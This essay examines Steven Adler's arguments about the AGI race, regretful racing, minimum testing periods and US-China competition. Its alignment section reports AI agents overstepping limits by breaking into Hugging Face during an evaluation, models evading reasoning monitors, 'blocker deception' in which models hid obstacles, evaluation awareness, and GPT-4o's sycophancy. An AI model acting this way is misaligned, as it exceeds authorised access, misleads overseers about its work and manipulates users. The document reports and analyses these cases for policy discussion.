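# Steven Adler on the AGI race and international coordination

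## Steven Adler and his January 2025 warning

Steven Adler is an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from December 2020 until November 2024. Since then he has written and spoken independently, mostly about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Adler argues that competition pushes AI companies, and the United States and China, to take risks they would avoid if they could trust their rivals to hold back. He wants minimum safety rules that bind every competitor, and agreements that let each side check whether the others are complying. His argument first reached a wide audience in January 2025, when he announced on X that he had left OpenAI and briefly explained why the race frightened him.

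### Four years at OpenAI

Sources disagree about when Adler joined OpenAI. *OpenAI employee ‘terrified’ of AI pace quits ChatGPT creator* (Cuthbertson, 2025), an article in The Independent, gives March 2022. Adler gave December 2020 in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He recalled that within about a week of his start, his manager Mira Murati called to tell him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, which would be hard to misdate. His profile on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, also puts him at OpenAI from 2020 to 2024. The Independent's date is almost certainly wrong.

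OpenAI then had about 180 employees and no content policy. Adler's first job was to work out which uses of its language model GPT-3 the company would allow and how to catch the rest. The existing filter was so inaccurate that he started by resetting the confidence level at which it flagged a text. He went on to lead the deployment of GPT-4, from shortly before its training ended until the first approvals for early use. OpenAI worried that the launch would speed up the whole industry, and it asked a panel of skilled forecasters how the public would react to a loud or a quiet release. Adler recalls that some staff cared mainly about whether people could do harm with GPT-4 itself. Others thought the launch might start a race, and that no amount of further testing of GPT-4 could resolve that concern. People inside OpenAI were therefore already arguing about the worry in his thread about two years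 before he posted it.

After GPT-4 he moved to OpenAI's governance team, where he and Rosie Campbell led the work on dangerous-capability evaluations. These test whether a model can do things like deceive a person, help with a biological weapon or carry out AI research. Most tests of language models at the time were multiple-choice quizzes. Adler's team built longer, interactive tasks and kept each task separate from the "solver", the prompts and tools a model uses to attempt it. This mattered because a low score may reflect the way a model was tested rather than a lack of ability. GPT-3.5, for example, often failed because it misplaced brackets in JSON, a common data format. A tester who took that for a lack of ability would have underestimated the danger, since a user could correct the brackets with simple software. Adler returned to this point on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal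 publication Lawfare, warning that the statement "there is no evidence" can conceal a good deal of untruth, especially where a company has no incentive to produce any evidence (Frazier and Adler, 2025).

His last post was on the AGI Readiness team under Miles Brundage. The team asked what it would take to be ready if OpenAI, or anyone else, succeeded in building AGI. Adler worked mainly on "personhood credentials", a way to prove online that you are some real person without revealing which one, now that AI agents can pass for people. The team also tried to split AGI into levels, because people who argued about its arrival often had different things in mind. (The definition above has the same looseness. "Most intellectual tasks" leaves open how many, and how well.)

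BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* dates Adler's departure from OpenAI to mid-November 2024, more than two months before he made it public. In the spring of 2025 he published regularly in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He proposed a minimum testing period for new models on 16 April, argued against relying on a "race to the top" on 30 April, and wrote about the competition between the United States and China on 22 May. He also joined eleven other former employees in a brief to the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company's nonprofit should keep control of it.

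That makes him a partisan source, though a fairly careful one. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his knowledge of the Anthropic split was secondhand and that he did not know what motivated OpenAI's leaders. He added that even from the AGI Readiness team, it was sometimes hard to tell which models were coming and what they would be able to do. His evidence is best on the things he ran: product policy, GPT-4's early deployment and the tests. Like everyone else, he is guessing about executives' intentions, though with somewhat better information.

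### The thread of 27 January 2025

Adler posted his thread on a Monday when the Chinese company DeepSeek's new model was already alarming American investors, and the press linked the two events. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article, described him as criticising a race between leading labs and "global superpowers". The sentences it quotes mention labs but no countries. Fortune added the superpowers, though Adler did discuss them a few months later. The Independent wrote that he was stepping down amid concerns about where AI was heading, and it ran his words alongside a 2022 survey in which researchers estimated the odds of an existential catastrophe. Adler wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development, and he wondered whether humanity would last long enough for him to need retirement savings. In the posts that the two outlets quote, he gives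 no reason for leaving, and he expresses fear without giving odds or making a forecast.

The argument underneath has several parts, which need different kinds of support.

"No lab has a solution to AI alignment today," Adler wrote in January 2025. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Fortune defines it as keeping AI working toward human goals and values, which is a higher standard because developers can intend bad things. The labs Adler meant are the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

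Adler then predicts that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time", presumably meaning that racing makes it less likely that someone solves alignment before someone builds AGI. Racing certainly brings AGI sooner, but it may bring a solution to alignment sooner too. Suppose that at a calm pace AGI would take twelve years and alignment ten. If a race halves only the time to AGI, AGI arrives in year six, four years before alignment is solved. If it halves both times, alignment is solved in year five, a year before AGI arrives.

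The prediction therefore also assumes that a race speeds up alignment research less than it speeds up everything else. Adler did not argue for this premise in the thread. Against it, stronger models are more useful to study and are better research assistants, and Adler himself grants that a company learns from putting its systems into use. In favour of it, some safety work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. He told Frazier that certain tests need weeks, while companies increasingly allow only days between finishing a model and launching it. Secrecy also hinders safety work, because a company that guards its methods from rivals also keeps them from some of its own safety staff. I can't estimate the size of the effect from this evidence, and Adler gives only its direction.

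Later in the thread, Adler explained why nobody slows down. Even if one lab wants to build AGI responsibly, he wrote, others "can still cut corners to catch up", and this "pushes all to speed up". He called the result "a really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no party gains by changing course alone, even if it is bad for all of them. It is hard to deny that rivals can cut corners. Whether this makes companies speed up is a causal question, and Nolan reported an example from the same day, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring some releases forward in response to DeepSeek. This shows that a rival's progress can move a launch date, but not that anyone skipped a test. Adler later named the pattern "regretful racing".

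He closed by hoping that labs would be candid about the "real safety regs needed to stop this", but he named no regulation. In the May 2025 interview, he said that companies tend to say their practices are safe enough. He would prefer them to admit that the work carries a lot of risk and that they are rushing, though they do not want to, because everyone else will. He did not expect many to say so in public, but hoped they would at least tell governments in private. He gave the example of export controls on chips, where the first lab to call for tighter controls risks losing the goodwill of Nvidia, whose chips it needs. In his comments on GreaterWrong, he suggests that a company can get round this by promising to do something if named competitors do it too, and by making clear whether it objects to a policy itself or only to adopting it alone.

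### Has any lab solved alignment since?

Adler's factual claim was about January 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. The labs' own documents are the best place to check whether it still holds, because a lab with a solution would have strong reasons to announce it.

The strongest evidence of progress comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model in the launch announcement and described a new test that drew on an incident in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the targets they had permission to touch. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in production, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%.

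That is a large improvement on an important failure, though OpenAI already knew about the failure and designed the test around it. The true failure rate may also be above zero. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a hundred trials that is 3%, which is a lot for a system that acts thousands of times a day.

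OpenAI's safety overview for the same model is more guarded. One of the company's main defences is monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. It found no sign of models hiding their reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the problem may be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, it judged Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

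OpenAI released the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that they scored roughly the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. On two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had stopped them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, removed much of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the technical safety document for the launch, covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that document, quotes a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. This bears on all the other results, because a good score is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

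Interpretability researchers hope to get around this problem by reading a model's goals directly from its internals. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's shift to a more pragmatic version of that work, built around safety problems that researchers can test on today's models. One example that influenced him was a study by Anthropic's interpretability researchers of evaluation awareness in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the same problem of a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

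Adler's claim therefore still holds in December 2026. For current products, it is reasonable to judge alignment by degree rather than require a "solution", and by that standard it has been improving. When a model misbehaves, the company builds a test for the misbehaviour, and the next model passes. But this way of working depends on surviving each failure and noticing it. Adler is concerned with AGI and with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields, where he thinks a developer may not get a second attempt. None of the documents above offers a method that its authors would trust for such systems.

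The time left to solve alignment may be shrinking. In the Astra announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that the model had in effect reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to cope with unfamiliar environments. One benchmark result doesn't establish AGI, but there is now less reason than in January 2025 to think that alignment research has decades to catch up. The race may not be why alignment remains unsolved, since the problem might have stayed unsolved at a slower pace too.

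### Alignment among AI's other impacts

Adler worries about more than alignment. When Frazier asked him to define AI safety, he preferred to talk about the impacts of AI, which he divided into three. The first is conflict between states, chiefly the United States and China, over who develops AI and how they use it. The second is keeping control of AI systems and preventing their worst uses, such as help with biological weapons. The third is what happens to society even if the first two go well, including the effects on work and people's sense of purpose.

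Adler thinks most people who say "AI safety" mean the second, which he divides further using a framework from Google DeepMind. Misuse is a person doing harm with AI. An accident is a system failing at a job its users thought it was fit for. Misalignment is a system pursuing goals its developers did not want. He regards teaching chatbots not to say rude things as a watered-down version of the problem, closer to brand protection.

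The January thread belongs to the last of these subdivisions, but state rivalry also affects it. Adler told Frazier that no frontier company believed it could stop a determined Chinese government from stealing its models. A company can also release a model with open weights, publishing the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run and modify it. Adler thinks open source is generally great, but he counts this as a risk to weigh. Whether a model is stolen or released, the developer's safeguards stop protecting anyone once another party runs the model without them.

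He pays far less attention to the third category, and slowing the race would not resolve it. Even if every lab and both governments agreed to go slowly and kept their word, AI could still put a great many people out of work, though they would have longer to prepare.

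## Why competition makes AI companies less careful than they would choose to be

In his January 2025 thread, Adler described a race that no lab could leave on its own. Later that year, in a conversation with Frazier, he explained why and called the pattern "regretful racing". Each party might prefer to slow down, but because it cannot make the others slow down too, it may decide that its best move is to race.

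### From safety costs to a race

Careful work takes time and is often inconvenient. For example, OpenAI wants customers all over the world to use its models, and hundreds of its own researchers need to modify them and move them between computers. Strict security makes all of this harder.

Rivals may not take on the same safety burden. OpenAI and Anthropic test whether their models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and add safeguards when the results are worrying. Adler suspects that many developers will skip this testing, and therefore the safeguards, as they catch up. He compares this with American car crash tests, which drive a car into a wall at a standard 35 miles per hour. AI companies set their own tests, so a company that fears the result at 35 can do the equivalent of testing at 10 and report that the car is safe.

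Labs also believe that if they fall behind the frontier, they will lose their say in how AI develops. By that reasoning, a company that secures its models perfectly but falls behind has achieved little, because nobody needs to listen to it any more. So each lab looks for safety measures that let it keep its lead. Adler concludes that companies' safety practices are "absolutely not what they would choose" without competitors close behind.

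Anthropic gave much the same reason in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models become. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell short. The revision separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is fairly direct evidence for regretful racing, since a company known for caution cited its rivals as a reason to promise less. However, a company that simply wanted to go faster might have made the same argument.

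OpenAI's 2018 charter offers a different answer to the worry about influence. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Adler cites this "merge and assist" clause as part of the public-spirited OpenAI he joined in 2020. But someone at OpenAI would have to decide that a rival deserved the help, and Adler remarks that the heads of the AI companies seem to mistrust each other deeply. In his telling, OpenAI was founded because people did not trust Google DeepMind, and about four other organisations because people did not trust OpenAI. He also notes that OpenAI now depends for computing power on partners such as Microsoft and Oracle, which want to earn a profit. These partners would be unlikely to welcome a decision to hand the work to a competitor.

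### Two labs deciding whether to hurry

How hard it is to escape such a race depends on what a lab gains by hurrying while its rival is careful. In a simple example, two labs each choose whether to be careful or to hurry, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the payoff to one of them. Adler gives no numbers, so these are illustrative.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
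| Lab is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Lab hurries | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose first that a lab gets 5 points if it hurries while its rival is careful. It would get only 4 if it were careful too. If its rival hurries, the lab gets 2 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. Each lab therefore hurries whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help here, because a lab that was certain its rival would be careful would still do better by hurrying.

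Now suppose that hurrying alone yields only 3, perhaps because a rushed product damages the lab's own reputation. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careful. Care then yields 4*p* on average, and hurrying yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is greater than two-thirds. Two well-meaning labs can therefore both be careful without anyone forcing them if they trust each other, but will both hurry if they don't.

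In the second version, care becomes much harder to justify as the number of rivals grows. If a single hurried rival is enough to spoil the benefit of care, a lab with five rivals needs to be more than two-thirds sure that all five will be careful. If the rivals choose independently and are equally likely to be careful, the lab needs to be over 92% sure of each one.

Adler's idea of promises that depend on what competitors do works well in the second version. In the first, a lab would have a reason to make the promise and then break it, so someone has to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator can fine a lab an amount *f* for rushing. Being careful is then the better choice when *p* is greater than 2 − *f*. A fine of 1 or less doesn't change the lab's best choice. A fine of 1.5 is enough if the lab is more than 50% confident that its rival will be careful, and with a fine above 2, being careful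 is better whatever the rival does.

Adler's comparison with cars suggests that the first version is more realistic. He thinks the harm from a badly tested car falls largely on the person who bought it, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI products each week and the effects reach many more who do not. A company that hurries therefore bears only part of the consequences of an accident. Lawsuits and angry customers make it bear more of them, though how much more may differ from one risk to another.

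### Racing to the top and lifting up the floor

Anthropic hopes that competition can also make AI companies more careful, through what it calls a race to the top. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a company that does well on safety while staying competitive exerts a "gravitational pull" on the rest. Regulators, prospective employees and some customers come to expect the same of its rivals, who then have reasons to copy it.

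In his newsletter essay of 30 April 2025, *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler accepts that competition can push AI companies to be safer. When a model is unreliable, customers complain and the company hurries to fix it, and once one company finds a fix, its competitors need one too. He objects that this may not solve what he calls the adoption problem, which is getting every relevant developer to use safe enough practices. Pressure to be safer may improve most companies and still leave one dangerous. Anthropic often points to its safety framework as an example that others followed, but Meta took another 17 months to publish one. Adler remarked that if this is a race, it is "not a very fast one". He therefore wants to pair the race with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum safety practices that every frontier developer must follow. He adds that, to his knowledge, Anthropic had not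 claimed that the race was enough by itself.

The later record supports both parts of this claim. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, traces the first such frameworks to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined them later, but METR counted only twelve companies that had done so. That is still a considerable increase from none before September 2023. Companies also face scrutiny from their rivals' staff. Noam Brown of OpenAI, for instance, publicly criticised Anthropic for the way it ruled out dangerous abilities in AI research.

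A company's framework may also be a poor one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth, so a late starter can improve. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute's reviewers also described a decline between 2024 and 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models and sought defence partnerships. xAI and Mistral were already seeking such partnerships. Competition for contracts may explain part of this change, though the companies may also have changed their minds about defence work.

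### The twenty-cent test

Adler's favourite example of a missing precaution fits his theory less neatly than he suggests, because the precaution was quick and cheap. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. Adler concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI had not run the right tests. Anthropic had published suitable tests for free in 2023, and Adler ran them in about an hour for perhaps 20 cents.

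If labs skimp on safety because delay would let rivals get ahead, they would presumably drop the slow, expensive tests first and keep the ones that cost 20 cents. OpenAI had not run one of the cheapest tests available, though it already knew about the problem, which looks more like neglect than a reluctant response to competition.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the process for approving a launch. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but it scored well on the standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched, a decision it later called wrong. A useful test therefore requires more than the 20 cents, because someone also has to choose the test in advance and be willing to hold back a popular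 product that fails it. Competition could have made OpenAI less willing to do that, but the company's account does not mention rivals.

The remedy depends on whether the cause was haste or neglect. If all the labs agreed to slow down, they would have more time, but a company might still forget to run the test. A binding requirement to test for sycophancy would have helped in either case, though it might not have been enough. Adler tested ChatGPT after OpenAI's fix and called the results "extremely weird".

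Rinehart (2026) takes the opposite view of competition, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that the pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This argument has some merit, since a company will struggle to sell an AI agent that ignores instructions, and OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. But the users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, and OpenAI thinks that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy. Customers push companies much harder to correct faults that they notice and dislike than faults that they enjoy or cannot see, or that hurt somebody else. Companies also don't always use the tools that exist, as shown by the test that had been available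 online since 2023.

### A minimum testing period

Adler's most specific proposal for the floor is a minimum testing period. On 11 April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Five days later, Adler published *A "minimum testing period" for frontier AI*, with the summary "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." If every frontier developer has to spend the same minimum time on testing, none of them falls behind by doing so. In the two-lab example, this removes most of the reward for rushing alone.

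Adler told Frazier that he would like a norm of waiting at least a few weeks before a release, which would leave time for the slower tests. Companies might not use that time well, so the norm also needs some agreement about what to test and a definition of which releases count. The sycophantic GPT-4o was an update to an existing product, so a rule that covered only major new models would not have applied to it. OpenAI itself concluded from that release that there is no such thing as a small launch.

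Deciding when a required testing period should start is harder. Adler warned Frazier that the greatest risk may come before a model's public release, when a company's engineers first use it to write code, which could include the security software that keeps the model confined to the company's computers. A testing rule that applies only to public release could even make matters worse, since a company might delay both the release and the tests while its staff kept using the model. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS, Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced abilities for cyberattacks, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A wait of "a few weeks" before release could pass entirely during such internal use.

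The law has started to cover this earlier stage. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use, as IAPS explains. Supporters of the New York law made an argument close to Adler's. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* argued that a company whose competitors skip safety steps faces pressure to do the same, and that New York's minimum standards for cybersecurity had already dealt with a similar problem.

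Enforcement is weaker. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that these laws grew out of the companies' voluntary frameworks, so they punish violations but let the companies write the rules and check their own compliance. It quotes Adler's view that companies should not grade their own homework. The American federal scheme that most resembles a testing period is voluntary too. An executive order calls for agencies to seek agreements under which developers submit frontier models for a cybersecurity assessment before release, with a thirty-day window, and it states that it creates no mandatory permit. The Default State, a newsletter, argues that large American developers cannot really treat such a request as optional. If so, the scheme binds the companies that most need the federal government's goodwill, while the others can still rush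 their releases.

Some companies now say they would accept more regulation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman was open to mandatory testing before deployment but cautioned that the "right version matters a lot", according to reporters' notes quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for regulation in 2026, eight days apart. Under Anthropic's, the government would test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's was most detailed about overriding other rules and much vaguer about how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessments. A testing period can't work unless those three things are specified.

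A minimum standard also has to be public, because a small lab can hardly comply with rules it has never seen. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the major AI companies met American officials in August 2026 about rules that the government had not published.

### Can the companies coordinate among themselves?

Companies could raise minimum safety standards without waiting for a law. In May 2026 Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which, according to the MATS profile *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, works on standards and assessments for safe practices in developing frontier AI. Shared standards would let a company state exactly what it promises to do if its rivals do the same. OpenAI supports the general idea. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that outside evaluators should disclose which system they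 tested, which tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities and how they checked the results. Without those details, a company can still use a test that is too easy, like a carmaker running a crash test at 10 miles per hour.

Someone also has to do the assessing. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AI Safety Newsletter* in September 2026 that AI companies were discussing whether to audit each other, and in October that six of them had signed an accord with the White House. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, that the accord has a giant loophole, and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Rivals have the expertise to audit each other and a motive to find fault, but they may also share a motive to go easy on each other.

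On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and that a lab pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Adler has asked for this kind of conditional promise, which depends on a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word, or fragment of a word, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

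Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. That method could make a model far more capable without making it much better at predicting text, so a lab could stay under the limit.

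Any such agreement also risks breaking competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. A joint slowdown can look like a cartel even when its purpose is safety. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

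Even if the suit fails, the risk of another may deter companies from talking, and it gives a company that never wanted to slow down a respectable excuse. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A legal minimum largely avoids the problem, because companies can follow the same law without making agreements with each other.

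## Why being first would not end US-China competition, and the case of DeepSeek

An American law could stop Anthropic and OpenAI from undercutting each other on safety, but it would have little power over a company in China. Adler addressed this problem in two essays published a week apart in May 2025. In the first he considers what it would mean to win an AI race against China, and in the other he considers what happens when a company like DeepSeek catches up with a dangerous model.

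### A race without a finish line

In the earlier essay, *“Contain and verify” is the real endgame of US-China AI competition*, Adler argues that the word "race" gives people the wrong idea of how the competition could end. The first country to build AGI would not have won the way a runner who finishes first has, because its rival might build AGI a few months later. On OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, Adler had often thought about what would happen next if the United States developed powerful AI before China, and even did so safely.

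His example is an AI system that can disrupt nuclear command and control, the network through which leaders direct their nuclear weapons. If China had a system that could do this to the United States even a small percentage of the time, that would be a grave problem. An American system that could disrupt China's network more reliably wouldn't solve it.

Repeated attempts also raise a small chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At 2% per attempt, 35 attempts give slightly better than even odds. A defender who noticed the early attempts and repaired the weakness would do better, but the defender's own offensive system is not part of the formula. The danger depends on what the weaker system can do rather than on which side is ahead.

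Adler concludes that a good outcome for the United States might require containment, which means stopping China from ever reaching certain capabilities. He says China has the same interest in stopping the United States. He considers American leadership in AI a reasonable goal but objects that people treat it as sufficient, when the United States would still need to know that China had given up trying.

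The nuclear example is easier to accept than the policy, because few capabilities are so easy to classify. A model that is good at finding software flaws to fix is also good at finding flaws to exploit. Two governments could readily agree that neither should have an AI that attacks nuclear command, and still disagree about which general-purpose models come too close to having that ability.

Other critics dislike the race metaphor for different reasons. In a November 2025 interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, described the competition with China as having many dimensions, including the global "AI stack", the chips, models and services that other countries build on. A country can lead in one dimension and trail in another, which suggests competing well in each. Adler's objection would apply even if there were only one dimension and the United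 States led in it. Graylin's view is closer to Adler's. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent strategic advantage.

### What DeepSeek R1 changed

DeepSeek was an early test of how long a lead lasts. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 on key benchmarks, and the journalist Garrison Lovely estimated that it was about 27 times cheaper. DeepSeek also published the model's weights. On 27 January Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value, and total market losses came to nearly $1 trillion.

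Investors had been betting that leading AI would require more and more Nvidia chips. DeepSeek reported spending only about $6 million on the computing power to train V3, the model it used to build R1. That figure left out much of the cost of developing V3, and DeepSeek may also have trained its models partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. R1 was therefore better evidence that a Chinese company could catch up quickly than that it could do so for $6 million.

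The press linked Adler's thread to the crash, but the posts that Nolan and Cuthbertson quote don't mention DeepSeek, and Adler had left OpenAI two months before R1 came out. He wrote about DeepSeek four months later, after another model gave him a more specific reason to worry.

### A "DeepSeek for bioweapons"

Adler thinks R1 posed little specific risk because it reproduced general reasoning skills, which are not dangerous in the way that help with a weapon is (*Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Lawfare, 2025). In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use bioweapons.

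Adler expected a handful of other developers to reach the same level soon, and many more later. He saw very little "secret sauce" left in the industry. Models reliably became more capable with more data and chips, and Anthropic had no special technique that would keep others from doing the same. He used OpenAI's four-month lead over DeepSeek to gauge how quickly others could catch up.

He admits that public release dates are an imperfect measure of each side's position. OpenAI was rumoured to have had something like o1 for months before announcing it, in which case DeepSeek was further behind than the dates suggest. But another company might also have been secretly using a model that matched Opus 4.

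Anthropic protected Opus 4 with, by its own count, more than 100 security controls against theft, and it added defences against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering questions it should refuse. No law required these precautions, so Adler predicted that not every developer of such a model would take them. He chose DeepSeek as his example because anyone can download its models, nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy, and the company is outside American jurisdiction. Anthropic had tested DeepSeek's R1 and called it the most concerning model it had examined, with few if any guardrails against sensitive bioweapons questions, though R1 was not yet very capable in that area. Adler notes that Anthropic has an incentive to say so about a competitor.

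The argument has a gap, because "could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "can". Adler concedes that Anthropic might have overestimated the risk, that few people want to use bioweapons, and that laboratory materials may be harder to obtain than knowledge, but he doesn't find these possibilities comforting enough to rely on. His caution seems fair for a model that a company can still withdraw or monitor, and fairer still for open weights, which nobody can recall if the optimistic view turns out to be wrong.

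The essay spends little time on the benefits of open weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, another response to Opus 4, weighs these benefits against the risks. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, given to a congressional commission on China, describes one benefit that has helped Chinese companies in particular. Even major American firms use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet. These firms would lose that benefit under a ban.

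### How followers stay close

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research. Most drastically, a state could steal a model's weights, and Adler says no frontier company believes it could stop such a theft. Stolen weights perform exactly as well as the originals, so a theft could erase a lead of many months overnight. In that case, speeding up the American programme would speed up China's as well.

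Distillation is slower but requires no break-in. A developer asks a rival's model questions and trains its own model on the answers. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House's top science official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology to build its Kimi model, and said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips. On the same day, the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions over "industrial-scale distillation attacks".

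Chinese companies have also found ways around American limits on chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Other companies rented chips in data centres abroad, many in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department announced rules against such rentals on 16 November 2026. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) describes the rules as an attempt to cut China off without ruining American firms' business overseas.

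The resulting gap is still a matter of months. In 2026 Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and the lead in model capabilities at about seven months. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, said that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the lead at nine months at the end of November, up from a range of three to six months. He linked the increase to American moves against smuggling, renting and distillation, all in the same month. The remote-access rules were then less than two weeks old, so they can hardly have slowed many models, and most of any effect is still to come.

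These figures support Adler's claim that followers arrive within months. They also count against a strong reading of his remark about secret sauce, because even if everyone knows the methods, a company still needs chips, and governments have some control over those.

Lohn testified in April 2026 that American companies had lost the lead in open-weight models to Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one independent index on 3 December. So the most capable AI that anyone can download now comes from outside American jurisdiction, as Adler feared.

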